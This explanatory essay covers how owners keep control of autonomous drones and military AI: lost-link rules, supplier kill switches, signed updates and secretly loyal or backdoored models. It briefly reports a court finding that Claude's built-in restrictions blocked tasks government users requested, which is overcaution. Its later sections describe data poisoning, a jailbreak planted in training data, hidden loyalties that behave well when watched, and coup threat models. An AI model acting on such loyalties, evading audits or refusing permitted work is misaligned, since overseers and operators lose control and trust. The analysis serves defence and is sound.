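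Machines sometimes lose contact because of their communications provider. In August 2025, a global outage of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet network, left US Navy unmanned vessels bobbing off California (Jeans, 2026, *Starlink outage hit drone tests, exposing Pentagon’s growing reliance on SpaceX*). On the night of October 14, 2026, SpaceX restricted certain Starlink accounts without warning at the White House's request, according to Militarnyi's *Restrictions on Starlink* (2026). NV's *Ukrainian drones lose Starlink signal at speeds as low as 110 km/h* (2026) reports that Ukrainian drones then lost their signal at speeds as low as 110 kilometres per hour, and that troops cancelled some missions. A second link from another provider would help, but Altman (2026), in *Major Ukrainian Arms Maker Rethinking Future Reliance On Starlink*, writes that any alternative has "massive drawbacks".

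A drone that loses contact can't determine from the silence alone whether the cause is an outage, jamming or being out of radio range, so someone has to decide beforehand what it will do. Civil aviation emphasises predictability. In the United States, an unmanned aircraft that has lost its link may transmit transponder code 7400 and follow a procedure stored with its flight plan, so that air traffic controllers can keep other aircraft out of its way. The PX4 autopilot lets users choose in advance from responses that include returning, landing and holding position.

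| Response to a lost link | When it works well | What a jammer can achieve |
|---|---|---|
| Return to base | The drone's radio has failed | The coast is left unwatched, and false satellite signals may divert the drone on its way home |
| Land | The drone is over safe, friendly ground | The drone comes down in the sea or within the enemy's reach |
| Hold position | The interruption is short | The drone circles until its fuel runs out |
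| Continue the mission | The orders are still right | The commander can't recall the drone |
| Let authority lapse after a set time | The drone can do something safe without that authority | The drone loses its authority if the jamming lasts long enough |

These responses can be combined, for example by holding for two minutes and then returning. They can also fail without enemy interference. In August 2010 a US Navy Fire Scout helicopter lost its link during a test in Maryland. It should have returned to base, but because of a software problem it flew 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before its operators regained control. In September 2009 the US Air Force shot down one of its own Reaper drones over Afghanistan after the operators lost control and it stayed on a course that would have taken it out of the country.

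### Stopping or carrying on

A drone that stops when cut off can be disabled by anyone with a jammer, while one that carries on can't be recalled. More reliable radios make lost links rarer but don't prevent them entirely, since a strong enough jammer close to the drone can still drown out the signal.

Jamming in Ukraine has pushed designers towards drones that can continue an attack after losing contact with their pilots. Many attack drones now have terminal guidance, in which a pilot selects a target and software steers the last part of the flight, where jamming is often heaviest. In a 2025 report for CSIS, Kateryna Bondar wrote that autonomous navigation raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent. Those are wartime estimates, not the results of a controlled test, but even a much smaller improvement would explain why armies want the technology.

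Terminal guidance is a limited concession, because a drone that covers the last 500 metres at 25 metres per second is beyond recall for only 20 seconds. A patrol drone that carried on by itself could be beyond recall for hours. In that time the government might agree to a ceasefire, or a court might remove the commander, and the drone would not receive either update.

What a drone should do when cut off depends largely on what it is allowed to do. An unarmed drone that continues an outdated patrol mostly wastes fuel, so continuing is a sensible default as long as it stays inside its own country's airspace. An armed drone can have separate rules for flying and firing, so that after losing its link it keeps watching the coast but may no longer attack. An enemy could exploit this by jamming the fleet just before an invasion. A government that expects an invasion may choose to let cut-off drones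 attack, accepting the risk that it can't call off an attack, but it should make that decision before the link fails.

### Authority that expires

Hague Convention VIII of 1907 forbids unanchored automatic contact mines unless they become harmless within an hour after the person who laid them "ceases to control them". Computer scientists have a similar mechanism called a lease, which Cary Gray and David Cheriton described for file servers in 1989. A server gives another computer a right that expires after a fixed period unless the server renews it. If the two lose contact, the server can wait for the lease to run out instead of sending a cancellation.

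Suppose a patrol drone's permission to use weapons lasts 30 minutes and the command centre renews it every ten. If the link fails, the drone has between 20 and 30 minutes of permission left. A commander who wants to withdraw the permission but can't reach the drone has to wait up to 30 minutes for it to expire. An enemy can disarm the drone by jamming it for the same time. Reducing the period to five minutes, with more frequent renewals, would shorten the commander's wait but also let the enemy disarm the drone with less jamming. The choice depends on whether the government is more worried about a drone that fires without current authority or one that can't fire when needed.

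Like short-lived keys, expiring permissions depend on the drone's clock, so false satellite time could end a permission early or extend it. Expiry protects against lost contact and old orders, but not against a thief who controls the command centre, because he can keep renewing the permission.

Under a related rule in US policy on autonomous weapons, a system that can't finish an engagement within its set time and area should end it or ask its operator what to do. A drone without a link can't ask, so it would have to end the engagement.

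### Stop orders

A stop order is meant to work when something has already gone wrong, possibly at the command centre itself, so it needs a sender and a route that are independent of the normal ones. In American rocket launches, a safety officer outside the launch team can order a rocket's destruction, and the receiver that carries out the order is separate from the guidance system. Since 2017, some rockets have instead carried a computer that destroys them if they leave a planned corridor. This works without a radio link, but it depends on the computer having the rocket's correct position.

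An owner can let any one of several people call off an attack, but each person added means another key that could be stolen. A separate key that can only stop drones limits the damage, because someone who stole it could not send the drones anywhere or make them fire. The drones should still check a stop order as carefully as any other, since an attacker could otherwise ground the fleet by replaying an old one, which would be easier than jamming it.

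The content of the order matters too. If a false order makes the drones hold their fire, they can still watch the coast and the commander can correct the mistake, but she can't undo an order that makes them land in the sea. An owner could reasonably let any duty officer send the order to hold fire but require two people to send the order to land.

Sending the order by radio is usually the quickest part, since even the slowest MAVLink radio can broadcast a short order in a fraction of a second. OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that a central system could stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order, but that system works in data centres, where the computers stay in one place and have reliable connections. A patrol drone would travel 700 metres in 35 seconds, which may matter if it is close to a target. A drone that can't receive the order is a much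 greater problem.

Drones out of radio range receive stop orders and revocations only when they regain contact, perhaps hours later. Checking the fleet every minute instead of every ten would reveal a lasting takeover four and a half minutes sooner on average, but would not shorten that wait. For those drones, the lost-link settings and the expiry time chosen before take-off matter more than how quickly the order is sent.

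A drone that does receive the order may still fail to carry it out if an intruder has altered its software. The owner then needs a cut-off in separate hardware that the altered software can't reach, such as a switch that disconnects the weapon.

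## Can a manufacturer or supplier keep control of machines it has sold?

An emergency cut-off protects the owner only if nobody else can use it. Manufacturers often keep some power over machines they have sold, usually for a good reason such as repairing faults. The company that built the patrol drones might keep three such powers.

| Power | How the company could use it | Why checks on orders and software would miss it |
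|---|---|---|
| Sending updates | It changes what all 1,000 drones do | The update has a valid signature, and the company also supplies the new reference value |
| Switching off a service | It closes the account that gives the drones satellite internet | Nothing on the drones changes |
| Disabling the machine | It sends a shutdown command, or builds in a lock that triggers by itself | The command has a valid credential, and the lock is part of the approved software |

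A dishonest company, a government that gives it orders, or an intruder who takes over the company's systems could abuse these powers without stealing a key from the commander.

### Remote access to Norwegian buses

In 2025 Ruter, the public transport operator for Oslo and Akershus, tested two electric buses underground to shut out external signals, Fortune (2025) reported. One was a new bus from the Chinese manufacturer Yutong, and the other was a three-year-old bus from the Dutch company VDL. Only the Yutong bus could receive remote updates. It received them over a mobile connection with a Romanian SIM card, and the same connection gave access to the control system for its battery and power supply. Ruter concluded in *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* that Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.

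Ruter stressed that the danger was theoretical. According to ScandAsia, Yutong had legitimate access for maintenance. If its other buses in Norway have the same connection, Yutong alone could affect about 850 vehicles, based on EVMagz's count.

Yutong denies that it can control the buses remotely. According to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*, it installs updates only with the operator's explicit approval, and they affect comfort, display and diagnostic functions but not vehicle control. This account is hard to reconcile with Ruter's finding about the power supply. Even if Yutong always asks first, an operator needs to know whether the bus would reject an unapproved update.

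The bus had only one connection to the outside world, which made it easy to isolate. Ruter is now introducing a mechanism that delays incoming signals so its staff can inspect updates before they reach the bus. Ruter expects later buses, with more driver assistance and autonomy, to be harder to secure.

### SolarWinds: a genuine update with an intruder's code

The US company SolarWinds sells Orion, a program for managing computer networks. Intruders got into the system that built Orion and installed malware that replaced one source file with an altered copy during each build, then restored the original. SolarWinds signed the altered updates as usual and released them between March and June 2020. Up to 18,000 customers installed them.

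The customers' computers checked the signatures correctly, but this did not expose the change. Reading the stored source code probably would not have exposed it either, because the altered file was there only during the build. Rebuilding the program independently and comparing hashes could have exposed it, if the build was reproducible.

The intruders went further into only a small share of the networks they could reach, but that share included the networks of nine US federal agencies. The security company FireEye discovered the altered updates in December 2020 while investigating a theft of its own tools. The US government attributed the operation to Russia's foreign intelligence service.

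### Polish trains that locked themselves

A machine can also stop without any signal from outside. Impuls trains, built by the Polish company Newag, kept breaking down, often after servicing at independent workshops. One workshop, SPS, hired security researchers from Dragon Sector, who concluded that the trains' software contained deliberate locks.

Woźniak reports in *Newag admits* that some locks depended on satellite positions that matched the sites of independent workshops. Another condition was that the train had not moved for more than 21 days. One train locked itself every November 21 and December 21 and unlocked on the first of the following month. An independent workshop had been due to service it in November 2021. Poland's computer emergency team considered the findings trustworthy.

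Newag strongly denies installing any locks. It has said that its source code contains no such function and has suggested that competitors might have tampered with the trains. It also sued Dragon Sector and SPS for copyright infringement, demanding almost six million zlotys (about €1.4 million). In the lawsuit, Newag states that the researchers installed no modified software. Woźniak, a critic of the company, argues that this contradicts its earlier hints that they had. The statement counts against the theory that Dragon Sector added the locks, but it doesn't prove who did.

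The trial opened on August 28, 2024, and the judge refused Newag's request to close it to the public. SPS was preparing a counterclaim, and Poland's antitrust authority and prosecutors had also taken up the matter, according to Krechetov and Savenkova.

Dragon Sector told Railway Technology that nobody can update the trains' software remotely. Cutting Newag's connection would therefore have made no difference. If the locks were in the original software, attestation wouldn't have revealed them either.

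The researchers unlocked most of the trains by changing stored settings. They did not remove the date lock from the train that had one, because that required changing the program, and the train would then have needed recertification before it could run on public tracks. A safety rule against unapproved changes can also prevent an owner from removing an unwanted function.

### Starlink in Ukraine

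A company can stop a machine it didn't build if the machine depends on its service. In September 2022, Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate SpaceX's Starlink network near Crimea for an attack by sea drones. Reuters reported in 2025 that he had also ordered a cut in coverage during a Ukrainian counteroffensive in September 2022, but SpaceX called the report inaccurate.

By early 2026, Russian forces were using Starlink terminals too, some of them to operate drones. SpaceX and Ukraine's government responded first with a speed limit that disconnected terminals moving faster than 75 to 90 kilometres per hour, according to DroneXL (2026). They then introduced a "whitelist" of verified terminals. On February 5, SpaceX cut off terminals not registered in Ukraine, according to OSW (2026), a Warsaw research institute.

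A source in Ukraine's General Staff said Russian assaults then declined in some areas, according to bne IntelliNews' *Ukraine says Russian frontline activity drops after Starlink terminals blocked* (2026). Ukraine went on to retake more than 200 square kilometres, according to The Insider's *No connection*, though other factors may have contributed. Ukraine's defence minister said in UNN's *Starlink terminals on the "whitelist" are working* that some Ukrainian units also had trouble because they had not promptly submitted lists of their privately bought terminals.

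In this case the supplier's power helped a lawful government take a service away from its enemy. But the restrictions SpaceX imposed at the White House's request in October 2026 disrupted Ukraine's own drones. A whitelist protects an army only while the company that enforces it and the government with authority over that company remain on the army's side.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026 a dispute about a supplier's influence over military AI reached two US courts. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's AI model, Claude, for all lawful purposes. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but insisted on keeping its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. On February 27, President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using the company's products. A few days later the Pentagon formally designated Anthropic a supply chain risk.

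The Pentagon mainly argued that the government, not a company, must decide which lawful operations the military conducts. An under secretary said Anthropic had expected officials to call it in real time if they needed an exception to a restriction. He also said an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in a military operation. The department first warned that Anthropic might alter or shut off Claude during an operation, and later that the company might supply a "poisoned" update. Its lawyers argued that AI models are so "enormous and opaque" that the military can't evaluate them as it would hardware, according to Fortune's *Judge* (2026). Thayer (2026) similarly argued in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling* that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses.

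Anthropic acknowledged that the military makes military decisions. It argued that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare and that existing law did not anticipate the surveillance that AI makes possible. It offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier and told the department it had no objection to the operation in question. It also said that its restrictions existed only in the contract. It could not see the military's prompts or access, alter or shut down a model already deployed on military systems.

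On August 27 a federal judge, Rita Lin, ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, 2026). Lin held that the law the Pentagon had used was aimed at covert sabotage, not at open disagreement over a contract. The government had by then conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

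On September 25 an appeals court in Washington ruled 2–1 for the Pentagon in a separate case under a different law. The majority found "ample support" for the conclusion that Claude posed a national-security risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*). It noted that restrictions built into Claude had more than once stopped it from doing tasks that government users requested. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. At a hearing in May she had called the designation "a spectacular overreach" (Bloomberg Government, *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*).

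Anthropic asked the full appeals court on October 13 to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The company argues that the ruling exposes US companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026) expects the court to agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

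The evidence favours Anthropic on whether it can shut off a deployed model. That evidence came from a company executive's sworn declaration rather than an inspection, but the government did not rebut it. The Pentagon's worry about updates is harder to dismiss. Each new Claude model completely replaces the old one, and although the Pentagon and its cloud providers test it first, they might miss a well-hidden change. But Lin pointed out that many other software suppliers could also try to hide something in an update. Whether a supplier should be able to attach conditions to lawful uses is a separate question about authority.

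### The rule against "kill switches"

President Trump's memorandum of June 5, 2026, the source of the official definition of controllability, also requires US national security agencies to ensure that no commercial entity or adversary "possesses the capability" to prevent the use of an AI system that missions depend on, to disable or degrade it, or to materially modify it without federal knowledge and approval. The wording leaves some doubt about whether a company may keep the ability to disable a system if it needs approval to use that ability. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Signs Historic Directive on AI*, applies the condition of prior approval to disabling and degrading as well as modifying. That reading would offer less protection, because an intruder who took over the company's systems could use the ability without approval.

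Agencies may meet the requirement "through contractual clauses or other means". They must end contracts with companies that repeatedly violate the policy, but they can grant exceptions of up to a year. A contract can deter a company from using a kill switch, but it can't show that there isn't one. Nguyen and Horowitz write in *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* that a standard is "only as good as the means to verify it". The White House gave officials 120 days, until October 3, to submit standard methods for testing and verification. They may classify those methods, which would prevent outsiders from judging them.

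A buyer can isolate a machine, as Ruter did, to see what it tries to contact and what stops working. This is a good way to find dependence on an outside service but a poor way to find hidden locks. The Polish train with the date lock was unusable for about 21 days a year, so a test on one random day would have had only a 6 percent chance of catching the lock.

Reading the software is more thorough. Dragon Sector had to reconstruct the trains' program from the compiled files, which is slow, and Newag is suing over it. A buyer who obtains the source code, a reproducible build and the legal right to inspect both can do this much more easily.

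Inspectors can at least confirm that an AI model runs on the government's own computers and that the supplier has no connection to them. In *A retired general's warning* (2026), Robert Dees, formerly of the US Army, argues that the US government should go further and develop open models that it can audit and control. A supplier could then no longer withhold a new version, but auditing the model for hidden aims would still be difficult.

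### Updates that need more than one key

Many update systems rely on a single signing key. The Update Framework (TUF), which grew out of research published in 2010, divides the work among four roles with separate keys:

- The root role lists the keys that the other roles may use. Its own keys stay offline, and several holders normally have to sign a change.
- The targets role signs the hashes of approved files.
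- The snapshot role signs a list of which versions belong together, so that nobody can mix old files with new ones.
- The timestamp role regularly signs a notice of the latest snapshot. The notice expires quickly, so a machine can tell when someone is withholding updates.

Someone who stole only the timestamp key could hide new updates from the patrol drones but could not install his own. An owner can also require several signatures for any role, either separate or combined into one threshold signature.

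Uptane adapts TUF to vehicles, which may contain dozens of computers. One server, the image repository, holds all the approved software, signed with keys that the manufacturer can keep offline. Another, the director, tells each vehicle which of those files to install. Its keys are easier to steal because they have to stay online to sign different instructions for each vehicle. A vehicle's main computer installs a file only if both servers have signed matching information about it. An intruder who took over the director could make a vehicle install the wrong approved file, but not the intruder's own malware.

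TUF and Uptane would not have stopped the SolarWinds attack, because the company would have signed the altered program with every required key. They also don't limit the manufacturer if it holds all the keys.

A buyer can limit the manufacturer's control by requiring that the buyer also sign every update. An extension to The Update Framework (TUF) lets a machine require two separate repositories to approve the same file. If the armed forces ran one of them, the company could no longer change the drones' software by itself. But the company wrote the program that checks for both signatures, so the buyer has to inspect that program too. The officer who signs for the buyer also has to check each update, because otherwise the company could still make whatever changes it wanted.

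### Staged release and escrow

Installing an update on a few machines first limits the damage if something is wrong with it. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to all its customers at once. It withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but about 8.5 million Windows computers had already crashed. If the commander tried such an update on ten drones first, she would lose the use of only 1 percent of her fleet.

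Staged release works best against faults that show up quickly. The SolarWinds malware stayed inactive for up to two weeks after installation, so a two-day trial would probably have missed it. A dishonest manufacturer could also write code that activates only on a particular date or at a particular place, like the locks in the Polish trains.

Escrow is meant to protect the buyer if a supplier goes bankrupt or stops supporting its product. The supplier deposits its source code, build tools and documentation with an independent company, which releases them to the buyer under conditions set in the contract. The buyer should have someone build the program from the deposit to check that it is complete, because an incomplete deposit may be useless. If the drones accept only software signed by the manufacturer, the buyer also needs that signing key or a way to replace it. Escrow doesn't stop a company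 from disabling the drones, and it can't replace a service such as Starlink, which depends on satellites as well as code.

Woźniak suggests that organisations operating publicly funded systems should receive the source code, the documentation and a licence to modify the software from the start. That would give them time to learn how it works before they need to repair it.

### The cost of delaying updates

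The main argument against keeping suppliers out is that they also send security fixes. The WannaCry malware of May 2017 spread through a flaw in Windows that Microsoft had fixed 59 days earlier. An organisation that inspected the fix for two weeks could have installed it 45 days before the attack, while one that blocked all Microsoft updates would have remained exposed.

Attackers can sometimes find the flaw that an update repairs before the buyer has finished inspecting the update. They do this by comparing the old and new versions of the program, and AI tools may help them do it faster. If the drone maker issues 17 evenly spaced updates a year and the buyer inspects each one for two weeks, the fleet will have an update waiting on about 238 days of the year. On many of those days, attackers may know about a flaw that the drones still have.

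A buyer could inspect urgent fixes in a day and take two weeks to inspect other updates. But the supplier usually decides which updates to label urgent, so a dishonest supplier, or an intruder in its systems, could use the label to get the shorter inspection.

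## What if the AI on board serves someone else?

A buyer can inspect every update and still approve an AI model that favours somebody else. Suppose drone 417 passes attestation, so the commander knows it has loaded the approved model file. It receives a patrol order with her genuine signature and flies the route correctly. But during training, somebody taught the model to ignore one smuggling ring's boats. When those boats pass, the drone reports an empty sea, even though it passes every check on its software, keys and orders.

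Attestation can't detect the corruption, because the company computed the reference value from the corrupted model. Reading the model file doesn't help much either. A toy model might report a boat if twice its length in metres plus three times its speed in knots comes to more than 60. A 15-metre boat travelling at 20 knots scores 90, so the model reports it. If someone adds a rule that subtracts 100 for boats flying a certain flag, the same boat scores −10 and goes unreported. The 100 is easy to spot in such a short formula, but a real model contains millions or billions of numbers, and the preference may depend on many of them.

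An AI model gives off no physical signal of what it will do, which makes it harder to inspect than some missiles. The Soviet Union's banned SS-20 had the same first stage as its permitted SS-25, but inspectors could distinguish the two by their neutron radiation, according to Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem*.

### Loyalties, backdoors, stolen keys and errors

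*AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* defines a secret loyalty as an AI model's disposition to serve a particular person or group other than its stated principal, without operators, auditors or users knowing. The beneficiary might be a hostile state or an executive at an AI company. A fleet openly built to obey one leader may also be dangerous, but its loyalty isn't secret.

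A simple backdoor links a fixed trigger to a fixed response. *The IC is Reigning-in Trojan AI Intruders*, from IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community, gives the example of a model that treats anyone wearing a certain military patch as a civilian. An attacker who builds in a secret loyalty instead gives the model a goal, which is to serve a particular beneficiary. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* explains that the model then has to work out what would help the beneficiary in each situation, and whether acting would risk discovery.

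| Problem | Example in the patrol fleet | What sets it apart |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen key | A thief orders 100 drones inland | The model works as intended, but the order came from the wrong person |
| Ordinary error | The model misses small boats in fog | The mistakes don't consistently help one party |
| Simple backdoor | The model ignores any boat with a certain mark on its roof | One trigger always produces one response |
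| Secret loyalty | The model ignores the ring's boats one night, reports a false sighting elsewhere the next, and behaves properly when a patrol boat is near | The model chooses when and how to help |

*A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* classifies loyalties by how many situations activate them and how much choice the model has in what it does. A narrow loyalty, which activates only in particular circumstances, is closer to a backdoor.

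Favouritism can also arise by accident. In July 2025 users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's opinions before answering some political questions. xAI said this was unintended. So if a drone ignored one group's boats, that would be a good reason to ground it, but not proof that anyone planned the favouritism.

### Would this matter for a military fleet?

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) argues that secretly loyal military machines could pass their security tests and later seize power for a hidden beneficiary. This would require someone to install the loyalty, testing to miss it, many machines to run the affected model, and those machines to act together before anyone could respond.

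Installing a simple backdoor is clearly possible. *AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) reports that in 2025 a security researcher called Pliny the Liberator let users bypass the safety rules of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 by planting text in public code repositories used to train it. The paper also cites an experiment in which 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor in language models, even though the largest was more than 20 times the size of the smallest.

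Researchers have trained narrow loyalties into openly available models too. It is not yet known whether current methods can produce a broad loyalty, in which the model judges for itself when and how to help. Banerjee and Aarne thought the models of early 2026 lacked the awareness and agency to scheme for an attacker, but expected this to change soon. Models have improved since. But the model a drone uses to recognise boats is much simpler than a leading language model. It could contain a backdoor, but it probably couldn't plan on anyone's behalf. A broad loyalty would be more plausible in a planning model at the command centre, where it could affect all 1,000 drones.

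Tests can miss hidden behaviour if they never create the conditions that trigger it. If one scene in a million contains the trigger, a test on 10,000 random scenes has only a 1 percent chance of including it. Retraining may not remove the behaviour. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which hidden behaviour persisted through standard safety training, and some of that training seemed to teach the models to recognise their triggers better. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) reports that testing from the outside often missed narrow loyalties, while checks of the training data could identify the suspect examples.

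An attacker can't count on success, though. Someone who plants material in public data doesn't know whether the developer will use it or whether later training will erase its effect. Auditors who know where to look may also find the hidden loyalty. VentureBeat's *Anthropic researchers forced Claude to become deceptive* reports that Anthropic built a model with a hidden objective and then detected it with several auditing techniques. But one successful exercise doesn't show how often auditors would find a loyalty that a state had tried hard to hide.

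The patrol drones all run one model, so a single corrupted file would reach all 1,000. An armed force as a whole uses many types of drones, and Help Net Security lists American defence contractors that work with different AI companies, with Anduril working with OpenAI, Palantir with Microsoft and Lockheed Martin with Meta. That variety protects less if many types of drones use the same recognition software. Forethought also thinks one AI developer might get so far ahead that it becomes the military's main supplier.

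The least certain part of the argument is that the machines would act together and win. Forethought notes that coups have succeeded with just a few battalions when other forces did not intervene. The Viasat attack shows how quickly central commands can disable machines, but using machines to hold a capital is much harder. Drones need people to refuel and repair them, and those people can refuse. Forethought also says that the danger depends on AI being much more capable than it was in 2025 and on armed forces having deployed it widely.

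Smuggling requires no such coordination. A model could hide a few boats every month for years. For a patrol fleet, there is therefore better support for worrying about a simple backdoor of this kind than about a coup, although a coup would be far worse.

### What detectors can find

The best evidence on detection comes from IARPA's TrojAI programme, which tested ways to find backdoors in finished models. Reese and colleagues describe two main methods. One looks for statistical oddities in the numbers that make up a model. It is fast but works best when the model is small and there are clean models to compare it with. The other works backwards from the model's possible responses to find an input that acts as a trigger. It needs more computing power but was arguably the most successful method in the programme's competitions.

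The patrol drones' recognition model is small enough for these methods to be useful. For large language models, Reese and colleagues consider traditional detection obsolete, because there are too many possible inputs and a trigger can be an abstract idea. Methods that work on images also often fail on text. The programme found that models can develop accidental triggers, for example by associating cows with grass, so a detector may flag a model that nobody has attacked. No known method is certain to remove a backdoor without damaging the model.

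A model with a broad loyalty may have no fixed trigger, so searching for one may find nothing. Auditors can instead test whether the model favours particular beneficiaries. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* estimates about 25 high-priority candidates, mostly senior officials and AI company leaders, or up to 2,000 if the list includes technical staff with access to training. If an auditor ran 200 pairs of tests for each candidate, changing only who would benefit, the short list would require 5,000 pairs and the long one 400,000. Neither list would include a local smuggling ring, so the commander would need her own list.

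### Records of data and changes

Banerjee and Aarne set out the fullest published plan for preventing and limiting such attacks, though they consider every part of it "significantly underdeveloped". They want developers to record where and when they obtained their training data, which AI model produced any synthetic data, and every edit they made to the data. Developers would also keep copies on storage that nobody can overwrite, and hash the data regularly to detect tampering. These records can't prove that the data is harmless, but if the drone maker learns that one supplier's boat photographs had false labels, it can use them to find out which models were trained on those photographs.

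Filters can remove some harmful data before training, but they would have to be extremely accurate. A filter that caught 99.9 percent of planted text would force an attacker to plant a thousand times as much. Banerjee and Aarne estimate that even this larger amount would be only about 0.0003 percent of the text used to train a very large model.

They also recommend signing each saved version of the model, so that a comparison would reveal a swap. This is harder during training, because the model keeps changing and there is no fixed version to compare it with. A complete history would need a snapshot of every step. For a one-gigabyte drone model trained in 100,000 steps, that would take 100 terabytes, or about five large hard disks. For a two-terabyte language model trained in as many steps, it would take 200 petabytes, or about 10,000 such disks. Auditors could do without most of the snapshots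 if they could repeat the training and get the same file, as with a reproducible build, but training doesn't normally give exactly the same result twice.

Developers routinely save occasional snapshots, but complete records are still mostly a plan. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) sets a target of January 1, 2027 for central records of all the company's critical AI development. AI systems would search these records for signs of tampering by employees, intruders or AI models.

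### Restricted and logged access

Someone with enough access to corrupt a model may also be able to alter the records. Banerjee and Aarne therefore recommend that more than one person approve any change to the training data, the filters or the model in service. The log should show who approved a release and what tests they ran, and someone independent should check that the released model is the authorised one.

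Senior executives are the hardest people to restrict because they can often override security rules. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* recommends applying the same limits to them as to everyone else. *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs* suggests monitoring what people tell the AI systems that help develop new models, since an insider would probably need such a system's help. Neither measure helps much if the executive under suspicion also controls the monitoring.

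By October 2026, Anthropic was running a prototype on its production systems to check whether outputs come from a particular set of weights, the numbers that make up a model. The company also signs all the internal traffic that carries its models' text, which has caught one rare, harmless fault. Anthropic's *Previous goals* (2026) explains that the aim is to counter attackers who modify a model after training. Like attestation, the check wouldn't expose a loyalty introduced during training.

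### Independent audits

Banerjee and Aarne think an auditor who can only question a model and read its answers is unlikely to find a well-hidden backdoor or loyalty. They recommend also examining the model's internals at every stage of development. Forethought would also give auditors the training data, the code that produced it and the history of changes to that code, and prefers auditors from outside the company.

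Companies already do part of this themselves. Anthropic examines its models' internals as part of its safety assessments and publishes some of the findings. It also reviewed samples of its training data to check that they fitted the principles it publishes for its models, but it no longer does so routinely because it found nothing that existing checks had missed. Dropping the routine review saves staff time and is sensible if the other checks are good, but a review would also find nothing if someone had hidden the harmful data well enough.

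Outside audits with this much access are less established. Anthropic has committed to embedding independent evaluators in the company and planned to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments could support such work. Banerjee and Aarne propose government-run exercises in which experts try to corrupt models on test systems, starting with one or two volunteer companies. Participation could become compulsory in the third year for developers with large federal contracts. Reese and colleagues recommend that organisations create a dedicated testing team or certification body to examine models before critical use.

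### Models from separate developers

Buying models from several developers can keep one compromise from reaching the whole fleet. Forethought recommends this for military AI. Banerjee and Aarne suggest it only in a footnote about government employees using different companies' models to check each other's work. For fleets, it remains a proposal. Contractors may work with different AI companies without checking one another.

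Suppose each developer has an independent 2 percent chance of supplying a corrupted model. If one developer supplies all 1,000 drones, the commander has a 2 percent chance of losing the whole fleet. If five developers supply 200 drones each, the chance of losing all 1,000 falls to about one in 300 million, but the chance that at least one group is corrupted rises to almost 10 percent. The average number of corrupted drones is 20 in both cases. Splitting the fleet protects against a coup much better than against smuggling, since a smuggling ring may need only the 200 drones on its usual route.

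Having models from two developers examine every picture would help more with smuggling, because one could flag a boat that the other ignored. The chance that both models are corrupted would be 0.04 percent. But uncorrupted models disagree too. If they disagree about 1 percent of 10,000 sightings a day, staff will have 100 disagreements to examine each day, and those about the ring's boats may look like ordinary mistakes.

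The calculation also assumes that the developers are independent. Two companies may start from the same open model or buy photographs from the same supplier, just as several of Ronin's validators depended on one company. According to *How much should we worry about secretly loyal AIs*, one attacker is unlikely to compromise every leading developer, but it is more likely than not that one developer will pull ahead of the rest. If that happens, a military buyer would have to choose between the best model and an independent second opinion.

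### Using a model that may be compromised

Banerjee and Aarne's last line of defence, called AI control, is to assume that a model may be disloyal and limit the harm it can do. The patrol drones' model could be restricted to flagging boats, while separate software kept the drones on their routes and controlled any weapons. A disloyal model could then leave a boat unreported, but it couldn't divert the drones or fire any weapons.

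A second system can also monitor the model's outputs and block suspicious ones, although an attacker with access to the developer's systems might corrupt the monitor too. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* therefore advises governments to get their evaluation tools and their models from different sources. Several of these techniques, such as isolating a model and logging its outputs, are available now, but Banerjee and Aarne consider AI control the least developed of their approaches. It also has a drawback for the fleet's owner, who bought autonomous drones so they could make decisions without waiting for someone else's approval.

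## Which institutions can vouch for control when command itself is disputed?

Suppose every safeguard on the patrol fleet works. The drones run the approved software, the AI model has no hidden loyalty, and nobody has stolen a key. The vice president then announces that the president is too ill to govern and that he has taken over. The president's staff say the president is healthy and under arrest. The vice president tells the fleet's commander to send 300 drones over the capital, and she signs the order. The drones can verify that her key signed the order, but not that she was entitled to give it, because that depends on who is president.

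Replacing the commander's key doesn't settle the dispute, because the drones will accept any new commander the certificate authority certifies. The two sides would then compete for the authority's key, and whichever side got it could issue certificates that pass every check.

### Two disputes over nuclear weapons

Something similar happened in the Soviet Union on August 18, 1991, when opponents of President Mikhail Gorbachev confined him to his holiday house in Crimea and cut its telephone lines, along with the link between his nuclear briefcase and Moscow. He needed the briefcase to authorise the military to send launch orders. The next day Vice President Gennady Yanayev declared himself acting president, claiming that Gorbachev was ill, and the officers in charge of the briefcase took it back to Moscow. Defence Minister Dmitry Yazov, one of the plotters, had one of the two other briefcases,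 and the chief of the General Staff had the other.

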